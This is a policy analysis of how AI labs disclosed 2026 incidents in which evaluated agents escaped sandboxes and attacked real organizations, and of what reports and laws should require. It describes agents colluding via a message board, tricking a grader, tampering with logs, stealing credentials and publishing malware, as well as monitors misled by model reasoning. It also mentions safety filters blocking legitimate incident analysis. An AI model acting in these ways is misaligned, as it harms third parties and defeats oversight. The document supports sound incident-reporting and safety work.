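OpenAI is developing triggers graded by severity. They will cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The plan also specifies which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, notify affected parties or approve a restart. If staff receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

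The last rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the run went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. It is probably more valuable than the new monitoring OpenAI announced alongside it. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but people at OpenAI had already noticed the agents' behavior in May and June and had no rule for what to do next.

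The usual objection to low thresholds is that they would produce too many reports. Models often look for shortcuts, and OpenAI found that most of the cheating in its training runs was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. If every such attempt required a postmortem, engineers would soon write them carelessly and nobody would read them. Serious cases are much rarer. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 runs and reported in July that Claude got into a real organization's systems in only six of them.

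A workable reporting scale would therefore depend on how far the model got. For a blocked attempt, a log entry is enough, perhaps with a periodic public count of such attempts. If containment fails but the model reaches nothing outside the company, staff should write a postmortem before the next run, and the developer should mention the failure in its published evaluation results. Once a model enters someone else's system, the developer should tell the owner at once and the public within days, even if the damage is slight.

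It is harder to decide when a near miss needs a public report. The developer can keep it internal if its own safeguards prevented the harm. If only luck or an outsider prevented the harm, the developer should report the near miss as though the harm had happened. By that standard, AISI was right to publish.

Wrong results need a separate rule, since a harmless failure can still produce a misleading score. Kimi K3 damaged nothing, but anyone relying on its score would need to know that it had looked up answers. OpenAI's ExploitGym scores were also open to doubt, and OpenAI's technical report does not address whether they influenced any decision about a release or its safeguards. If they did, OpenAI owed a correction wherever it had relied on them.

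### How long the disclosures took

Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all published within about a week of discovering what had happened. They differed much more in how long they took to discover it.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 11–13 July | April onwards |
| Discovery | In the days before 16 July | Alert on 19 July | Review begun 23 July, cases identified 24 July |
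| Affected organizations told | No date given | 20 July | 27 July |
| First public notice | 16 July | 21 July | 30 July |
| Full account | 27 July | 26 August | 30 July, extended in September |
| **Break-in to discovery** | 5 days at most | 8 days | 12 to 16 weeks |
| **Discovery to public notice** | A few days | 2 days | 6 days |
| **Notice to full account** | 11 days | 36 days | None |

Anthropic's transcripts had contained evidence of its three cases since April, and its staff found all three within a day of starting to look. They stopped every cyber evaluation on the first day of the search. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion, so without the search these cases might never have come to light.

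OpenAI took two days to inform the public, counting from the alert of 19 July, or about eight weeks, counting from the late-May sighting of agents on the internet. It did not immediately suspect its own models even after Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared findings and realized that they were probably investigating the same intruder.

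If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a failure, a company that never checks for failures faces no deadline. Requiring companies to review evaluation transcripts within a set time after each run might therefore speed up disclosure more than shortening the deadline for publishing.

### A short notice first, or one full report

OpenAI published a short notice first and a full report later, while Anthropic finished investigating before it published one fairly complete account. Both approaches have advantages.

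A quick notice lets people protect themselves. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the intruder had reached customer data, but it could already advise users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It also listed what it did not yet know. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends this as the right level of certainty for a first notice. The detailed timeline and action counts followed on 27 July.

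Quick notices also prompt other companies to check their own systems. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start its search within two days. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report was ready, Anthropic might have started a month later and kept running its cyber evaluations until then. This is the best reason to publish early, and it applies even to notices with little detail.

The main argument against a quick notice is that a first version can mislead and is hard to take back. OpenAI took a week to correct the impression that its research prototype would be released. Its notice also called the test environment "highly isolated" and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. It left out the signals from May, June and 5 July. Security staff already knew about the 5 July compromise, though they may not yet have connected it with Hugging Face. For the next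 36 days, readers could reasonably believe that OpenAI had caught the problem at the first sign.

Writing for the public can also distract people who are still containing the incident. OpenAI did not finish shutting down its research model and the models derived from it until late July. But a short notice takes less of the responders' time than a full report, so this is more a reason to keep the first notice brief than to delay it.

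A company may also be praised for candor and then put off the full report. Three days after OpenAI's notice, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, as wanting far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". OpenAI had by then promised more details but given no date. It kept the promise, but under considerable outside pressure, which a less famous incident might not attract.

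*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for the law. Where a rapid report would hinder the response, it would require a simple notice first and a thorough report after the incident ends. This seems right for public reports too, as long as the first notice lists what is still unknown and gives a date for the second. Corrections should also stay visible. OpenAI handled this well by adding dated updates above its original text, so readers could see what had changed.

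### What state law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the main American law in force. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but takes effect in January 2027. The table compares both with the European rules and a bill in Congress. Its fourth column shows when OpenAI's report would have been due if the incident had qualified and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in.

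| Law | Status | Deadline for a first report | Due date for OpenAI | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 4 August | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | No duty to publish reports |
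| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the House | 7 days | 27 July | Reports exempt from disclosure |

OpenAI's voluntary notice on 21 July came before all of these deadlines. The more important questions are which incidents the laws cover and who can read the reports.

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI legislation, defines four kinds:

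- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

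A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the 2026 evaluation failures came close to these thresholds, so only the deception clause could apply.

That clause leaves out deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion covers only deception that the testers were trying to provoke. ExploitGym measures hacking, so a model that deceives its developer during an ExploitGym run could still fall under the law. California also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it, so OpenAI's internal research model could count.

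In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face incident met the whole definition. They thought the exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, since the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

The August reports considerably strengthened the evidence of deception. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and had tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI also found attempts to erase or alter records, but none that had changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. It wrote that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about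 deceiving the grader, but had made little effort to fool human reviewers.

The law does not clearly require the deception to succeed, so OpenAI's better defense may be that a program for marking answers is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. OpenAI (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it hard for the company to argue that the incident did not demonstrate an increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably owed California a report by the time it had this evidence, but a court could disagree.

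On the known facts, the other cases fall outside the law, which counts deception only when the developer is the one deceived. Claude deceived nobody at Anthropic, and there is no sign that Meta's model deceived Meta. AISI's case contained the most elaborate deception of the summer, but its target was the maintainer of an open-source project. Kimi K3 only read answers on a public website.

A developer can file a report under SB 53 without giving the incident's cause or any corrective actions. The law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the lack of a public filing doesn't show whether OpenAI sent one. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. The state must review developers'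 reports but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the definition makes reporting depend on facts, such as deception or increased risk, that often emerge only from a thorough investigation. They would require brief reports on a much wider range of events, including unexpected behavior and failures of safety measures, and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. OpenAI's experience supports them, since the evidence of log tampering became public more than a month after the first notice, well past California's 15-day deadline.

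New York's lawmakers replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, and the definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now matches California's. New York's law would therefore have covered the same cases as California's if it had been in force. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 also uses the same definition.

The deadline is the main difference. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) starts the 72 hours when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has, so a company cannot easily postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. Both states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

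A developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York's reports are also confidential, but the state office that receives them may make further rules about the information developers report after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), so it could ask for causes and fixes without a change in the law.

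### Europe and the exemption for research

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and asks for a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The EU has already adopted the sequence of a quick notice followed by a fuller report, but only for reports to regulators.

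It is unclear whether the duty covers a failed evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty applies once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was never on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. A developer can therefore argue that a pre-release evaluation is exempt even when it goes badly wrong.

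One reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's production servers were a real-world setting. But that wording seems meant for planned trials, and OpenAI intended its evaluation to stay in a sandbox. The other reply is that it would be odd if a developer had to follow the Act during a planned trial outside the laboratory but not when a laboratory test accidentally reached outside systems.

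The stronger argument for reporting the incident is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could answer that the tested version had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. But removing filters does not obviously make it a different model, so this part of the incident looks reportable.

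The argument for an exemption is stronger in the Anthropic and Meta cases, because Axios describes both as pre-deployment testing. It is strongest for Anthropic's internal research model, which was not on the market. It is doubtful that AISI's near miss had to be reported, because the attempt to plant malicious code failed. Kimi K3 was publicly available when it was tested, but reading a public website is hardly a serious incident. The European rules therefore fit the OpenAI case best, but only for the model with the smaller role.

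None of this would give the public an account to read. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to also make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires reports on failed evaluations. The most relevant proposal is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a listed event had occurred. The list includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

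The bill would have applied to OpenAI's early signals if the Commerce Department had designated the models as covered. A report on the late-May sighting would have been due in early June. The report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 4 July, the day the shared service went down, and the report on the compromise found on 5 July would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. OpenAI would have had to describe the agents' behavior to the government twice before the agents entered Hugging Face.

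An exception for evaluations applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behavior and was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting these conditions, because ExploitGym did not ask agents to attack OpenAI's own network, and the message board first appeared in training. Anthropic would have had a better argument, because it had told Claude to break into a target and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. But publishing malware on a public registry went well beyond an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise.

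The bill also covers near misses, which is unusual. It would require a report if serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as "the conduct of a third party" or luck. AISI's case fits this description closely, but the danger would also have to amount to a serious risk to national security or public safety. One malicious contribution to an open-source project might not qualify.

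In return for these broad duties, the bill offers developers protection. Their reports would be exempt from disclosure under freedom of information laws, and generally nobody could use them in court or in enforcement against the company that filed them. Authorities could still act on evidence they obtained independently. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. The Secretary would inform congressional leaders of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing. These terms would make candid reporting safer for developers, but people whose systems a model might attack would learn nothing directly from the reports.

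Moran's other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a much wider exception, which covers all structured testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a model hiding its actions from monitoring among the bill's reporting triggers. The draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the sponsors did not write the exception with the incident in mind.

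The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and three of its four triggers require no actual harm. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The AI Incident Reporting Act had one sponsor, a Republican, when the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

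## The factual record a report should give

California's law requires developers to give little more than a date and a short statement, but readers need much more to decide whether to believe a company's account of a failed evaluation. Eleven fields would cover most of that information, though a company may have good reasons to withhold parts of some. The table shows how OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's first post fill them in. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which published after a much shorter investigation than OpenAI's.

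| Field | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Gives | Gives |
| Model and version | In part: names one model, describes two | In part: names two models, describes one |
| Safeguards switched off | Gives | Gives |
| What the prompt told the model | Omits | In part: a summary, not the text |
| Intended and actual network access | Gives | In part: no count of runs with a connection |
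| Dated timeline | Gives, to the minute | In part: exact dates for the review only |
| Who detected the event | Gives | Gives |
| Impact on each party | In part | In part |
| Runs searched, and how | In part: "millions", with no count of affected runs | In part: exact counts, little on method |
| What remains unknown | In part: scattered remarks | In part: scattered remarks |
| Log of corrections | Omits | Gives: one entry |

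### The test and its conditions

A report should state the purpose of a test so that readers can judge whether that purpose justified the risk. OpenAI gives the usual reason, which is to choose safeguards before a release, but that does not fit a research model it never meant to release. AISI explains more exactly that it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, so it was evaluating the test itself as well as the models.

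The model's name and version let readers check whether they use it and whether it was involved in other incidents, as Mythos 5 was at both Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI's report also describes a third model that is easy to overlook. On 19 July, agents running on this model, another internal one, used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network. The model came from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, though OpenAI says its later training was different.

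A list of disabled safeguards lets readers test the assurance that ordinary users are safe. In July, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. Casar (2026) objected in a letter to the company that nobody outside it could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic had tested the claim by September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the July cases, and that a separate set in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. OpenAI ran its production review system on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Neither company says who approved testing without these protections.

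The most serious omission from OpenAI's report is the prompt, so readers need the independent investigation by Greenblatt and two colleagues from METR to learn what the agents were told. OpenAI's prompt told agents to use one particular vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Anthropic's prompt said that there was no internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. OpenAI's agents therefore broke an explicit rule of the exercise, whereas Claude had no rule about which systems were off limits.

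Readers also need to know what network access the testers intended the model to have and what access it actually had. These facts distinguish a model that broke out of a closed environment, as OpenAI's agents did, from one that used a connection somebody had left open.

### The events and the people affected

Readers can use the 69 entries in OpenAI's timeline to work out things that OpenAI does not state explicitly. On 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine in OpenAI's network. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert.

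The timeline covers the actions of agents much better than those of people. The 27 June alert, the advice to let the run continue and the 7 July restart appear in the report's text but not in the timeline. The timeline also has no entries between 13 and 19 July. Its first entry records an agent writing a file to the shared service on 20 April, but the account in the text starts on 8 May.

Exact times also let readers compare accounts. OpenAI and Greenblatt agree to within minutes on when an agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and on when agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server the next day. But OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials while Greenblatt mentions two, perhaps because they counted at different stages.

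Anthropic's post gives day-by-day dates for its review, but for the attacks it gives only the month of the earliest ones, April. Casar's letter dates the internal research model's attack to June. According to Anthropic's September assessment, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in.

The detection field shows whether a company's monitoring works. OpenAI says the activity that triggered its 19 July alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring missed that attack, and OpenAI traced it only because agents were still causing trouble six days later.

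A report should describe the impact on each affected party separately, including peripheral ones. OpenAI's report covers Hugging Face, its own systems, a customer of the cloud company Modal and an unnamed "Organization 1". It mentions in passing that agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. That list may be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that researchers later said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

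Anthropic's account of its worst case, the attack by Opus 4.7, became more serious in September, when Anthropic added that Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deleting records is a different kind of harm from reading them, and the company's customers would have wanted to know about the deletions in July.

### The record from the affected side

Hugging Face could fill in only some of the fields on 16 July. It knew how the intruder had got in and had checked that its published software was clean, but it knew nothing about the purpose of the test, the prompt or the safeguards. It also could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or one that anyone can download.

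Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days.

For the later technical timeline, Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from an outside sandbox they had used and matched them with its own platform's logs, according to a Hugging Face passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.exe.xyz. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) called the timeline "extremely detailed" and pointed out that OpenAI had still not explained how its agents got out.

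A victim's record is valuable because the developer does not control it. The two companies connected their cases by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI also reports that agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but that nothing reached released software. This last point matters to Hugging Face's users, and OpenAI's account fits what Hugging Face had found on 16 July.

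A victim can see what an intruder did but has to guess why. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His reading of the actions is reasonable, but OpenAI held the transcripts that contained the agents' written reasoning.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude attacked a real organization, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is not the chance that a model attacks a real system once it has internet access.

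Anthropic chose these runs because it believed Claude could have obtained internet access in them. Claude could attack a real system only in runs with a working connection, and Anthropic has not published how many runs had one. Dividing the number of attacks by the number of connected runs would estimate the chance of an attack given a connection. The estimate also depends on how many attacks the search missed. If the search found only half, there were 12 attacks. The table shows both effects, and every row after the first uses an invented number of connected runs.

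| Runs with a working connection | Search caught every case (6) | Search caught half (12) |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 11,750 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 833 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 83 |
| 100 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 8 |

Missing half the cases doubles the estimate. Not knowing how many runs had a connection could change it a thousandfold.

Four of the six runs were of the same evaluation, and Claude attacked the same company in all four, so the six runs are not independent events. Anthropic does not say how many times it ran that evaluation in total, so Claude may have attacked every time.

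AISI's figures are easier to interpret because every run had open internet access. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about 1 in 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other case. The gap between AISI's 1 in 12 and Anthropic's 1 in 23,500 suggests that Anthropic's figure is a poor guide to what happens when a model is online and stuck. The gap does not measure a difference in behavior, because AISI set a different task and counted a wider range of actions than break-ins. When Anthropic later simulated a misconfigured challenge that Claude could solve only by going outside its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

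OpenAI's report doesn't give the total number of runs. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Depending on what "tens of thousands" means, about 1% to 7% of the agents joined the attack.

A search can miss cases by leaving out relevant transcripts or by failing to recognize the attack in a transcript it includes. Anthropic's July search left out transcripts. The company had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Anthropic noticed in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident among the overlooked runs, which brought the total to seven runs.

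The second mistake is also possible. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. An AI system searching old transcripts could be misled in the same way.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a very small test. Adding a larger number of invented cases to the transcripts would have given a better estimate of how many real ones the search was likely to miss. Anthropic reports no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

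Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The rate looks almost 3,000 times lower than in July, although Anthropic had found one more attack, because Claude had no opportunity to attack in most of the added transcripts. Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the original 141,006 runs covered. Those details, plus the number of connected runs for each model, are about the minimum a reader needs to make sense of the figure.

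### Unknowns and corrections

AISI was the most direct about what it did not know. For example, it wrote that it could not say how likely such behavior was in other settings. OpenAI more often wrote that it found "no evidence" of something, such as another run having used a file that agents had tampered with. This could mean that investigators checked complete records and found nothing, or that the records were too incomplete to settle the question. A separate list of open questions would make clear which was the case.

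A list of unknowns might also have saved Anthropic from its biggest mistake. In July it wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, when it should have listed this question as unknown. In September it withdrew the statement, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

Anthropic's July post has one dated correction, from 3 August, which fixes the name of the evaluation in OpenAI's incident. The important corrections came in the September assessment, where Anthropic candidly set out its earlier position and explained why it had changed. But many people will find only the July post, so it needs dated updates like those on OpenAI's first announcement.

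### Whether the logs are reliable

Nearly every field depends on logs, and the agents under investigation may have been able to change them. Greenblatt and the METR researchers evaluated transcripts and judged that agents had made small changes to about 7% of them. OpenAI found that the logs its graders and monitors use were unaffected, but it does not explain how it checked this. Readers cannot tell whether the two findings conflict or concern different copies of the record.

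Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. Most of the transcripts that Greenblatt's team received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided more, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Readers learn far more from a check like this, which takes a paragraph to report, than from an assurance that the investigation was thorough.

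A report should also name any model that read the logs and say how much of its work people checked. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, which they could not have got through in that time without AI help. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They caught it making a number of errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Anthropic relied on Claude in much the same way.

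The best protection is a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face had one in its own platform logs. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the environment where Claude was tested, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs would show which outside machines Claude contacted, regardless of what it wrote about them in its reasoning.

### What developers should keep

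A developer can report only information it has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, mainly proposes a way to classify the causes of incidents, but it also sets out which records investigators need. It distinguishes what belongs in a report from what a developer should store in case an investigator asks for it.

| Type of record | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
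|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| The AI system | The exact version, links to public documentation, and settings such as the random seed | Details of training and a log of changes for each new version |
| Tools | What each tool was, what it let the agent do and what access it required | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and how the agent gained access |

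Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published everything in the middle column. Both left out settings such as the random seed, which someone would need to repeat a run. The information in the right-hand column would have helped at OpenAI, where the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for a run but no times for individual actions. Greenblatt's team had to estimate those times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

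The paper is more cautious about how long to keep logs. It recommends a default period that a developer can extend if an investigation requires it, with longer periods for riskier uses. It cites Anthropic's practice at the time, which was to store users' data for 30 days. That compromise is sensible for private conversations but would be a bad rule for evaluations, which usually have no user whose privacy needs protecting. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so under a 30-day limit the evidence would have disappeared about six months earlier. Storage costs are a fair objection when a company has hundreds of millions of transcripts, but a developer could at least keep the logs of its cyber evaluations for several years.

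Investigators may also need the model itself. Anthropic revised its July account partly because it could restart its models from chosen points in the old transcripts, change the evidence they were given and see whether their behavior changed. The paper recommends secure access for outside investigators who need to do the same. Such access is harder to provide when the model is dangerous, and OpenAI had good reason to stop using its research model. But it moved the saved copies into restricted storage and did not announce that it had deleted them, so an investigator could in principle still run the experiment.

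## Explaining the cause when the actor is a model

The cause a report names tends to determine what the company fixes. Engineers disagree about whether even an ordinary outage has one root cause. Someone who keeps asking why will reach a different root cause depending on where they start and when they stop. Google's outage in June 2025 happened because a policy had blank fields, the code could not handle them, and Google's systems copied the policy around the world almost instantly. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the outage would have been much smaller or would not have happened. Many engineers, including Courtney Nash, prefer to list conditions like these, which they call contributing factors. A list also gives the company several places to intervene.

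Evaluation failures are harder to explain than software crashes. Google's code crashed whenever it read a blank field, but a model may attack a real company in one run and stop in the next, even when the situation is the same. Because the model selects its own actions, a report has to cover the environment that made an action possible, the model's instructions and the training that inclined it to act that way.

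### Sorting the factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows its approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the organization and its supervisors down to the pilot's error. For AI agents, the paper proposes three groups of factors:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include its training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
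- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, more access than the task requires or false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. For example, the false statement that Claude had no internet access was a contextual factor, and Claude's misreading of real systems as simulated was a cognitive error. The scheme works less well for an agent that understands its situation and breaks the rules anyway. An investigator can classify that as a flawed decision, but doing so explains little.

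METR published its own framework on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has two parts. The first covers what the model did and why, including the conditions under which it acted, how its reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances. The second covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether the behavior emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

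The outside investigation at OpenAI answered much of the first part and none of the second. Greenblatt lists three topics as out of scope: how the behavior originated in training, OpenAI's planned fixes, and whether the agents would have done worse. One of the seven questions in scope, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. That question is reasonable, but it meant that outsiders examined the test's role in the incident while only OpenAI examined the training.

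### One incident as a causal tree

A causal tree starts with the harm and works back through the conditions that had to hold at the same time. In Anthropic's most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. This could happen only because the model could reach the company, it chose to attack, and nobody could stop it in time. The table breaks each of these conditions into factors and covers what might have happened without each one.

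| Branch | Factor | Would the harm have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model could reach the company | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the internet connection open | No |
| | Nobody checked the connection before the runs | Probably not, since a check should have found the open route |
| The model chose to attack | The simulated target was hard to reach | Probably not, since Claude looked elsewhere only after running into difficulty |
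| | The target had a real namesake | Not to this company, but perhaps to another |
| | The prompt said there was no internet access | Unclear, since the model recognized the company as real and carried on |
| | The prompt did not say which systems were in scope | Less often, judging by later experiments |
| | The model assumed it had permission and did not check | Probably not, if it had checked before attacking |
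| Nobody stopped it | Nobody monitored the runs live | Much less of it, since each run lasted at least 10 hours |
| | The usual classifiers were off | Probably not, judging by later tests |

In the namesake row, whether the shared name caused the harm depends on how one defines the harm. This company would have been safe if it had had a different name. But in another incident, a model that could not reach its fictional target searched the internet until it found another target it could break into.

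The open connection is the only factor whose removal would certainly have prevented the harm, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. That doesn't show that the connection was the root cause. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and found their own way out. Closing the connection would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company, but it doesn't address the middle branch of the tree, which concerns why the model kept attacking a business it knew to be real.

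### Misconfiguration or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were offline and ordered them to break into a target. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. None of the models pursued a goal of its own, and the newest stopped once it realized that its target was real.

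Opus 4.7 is the hardest case for this argument, because it recognized the real company and continued. Anthropic replied that the model took the company to be part of the challenge. By human standards that is a poor excuse, because a security tester who found that the target was a live business would be expected to ask whether the owner had agreed. Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

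Later experiments partly supported the July judgment in this case. Anthropic resampled Opus 4.7, which means restarting it partway through its old transcripts. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so a clear statement of scope would probably have helped. Anthropic still calls the model's behavior reckless, which is reasonable because a model shouldn't need a specific instruction to leave a real business alone.

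The same method produced evidence against Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software package. Researchers edited its transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the model gave some weight to whether its victims were real, but it needed far more proof than it should have before stopping.

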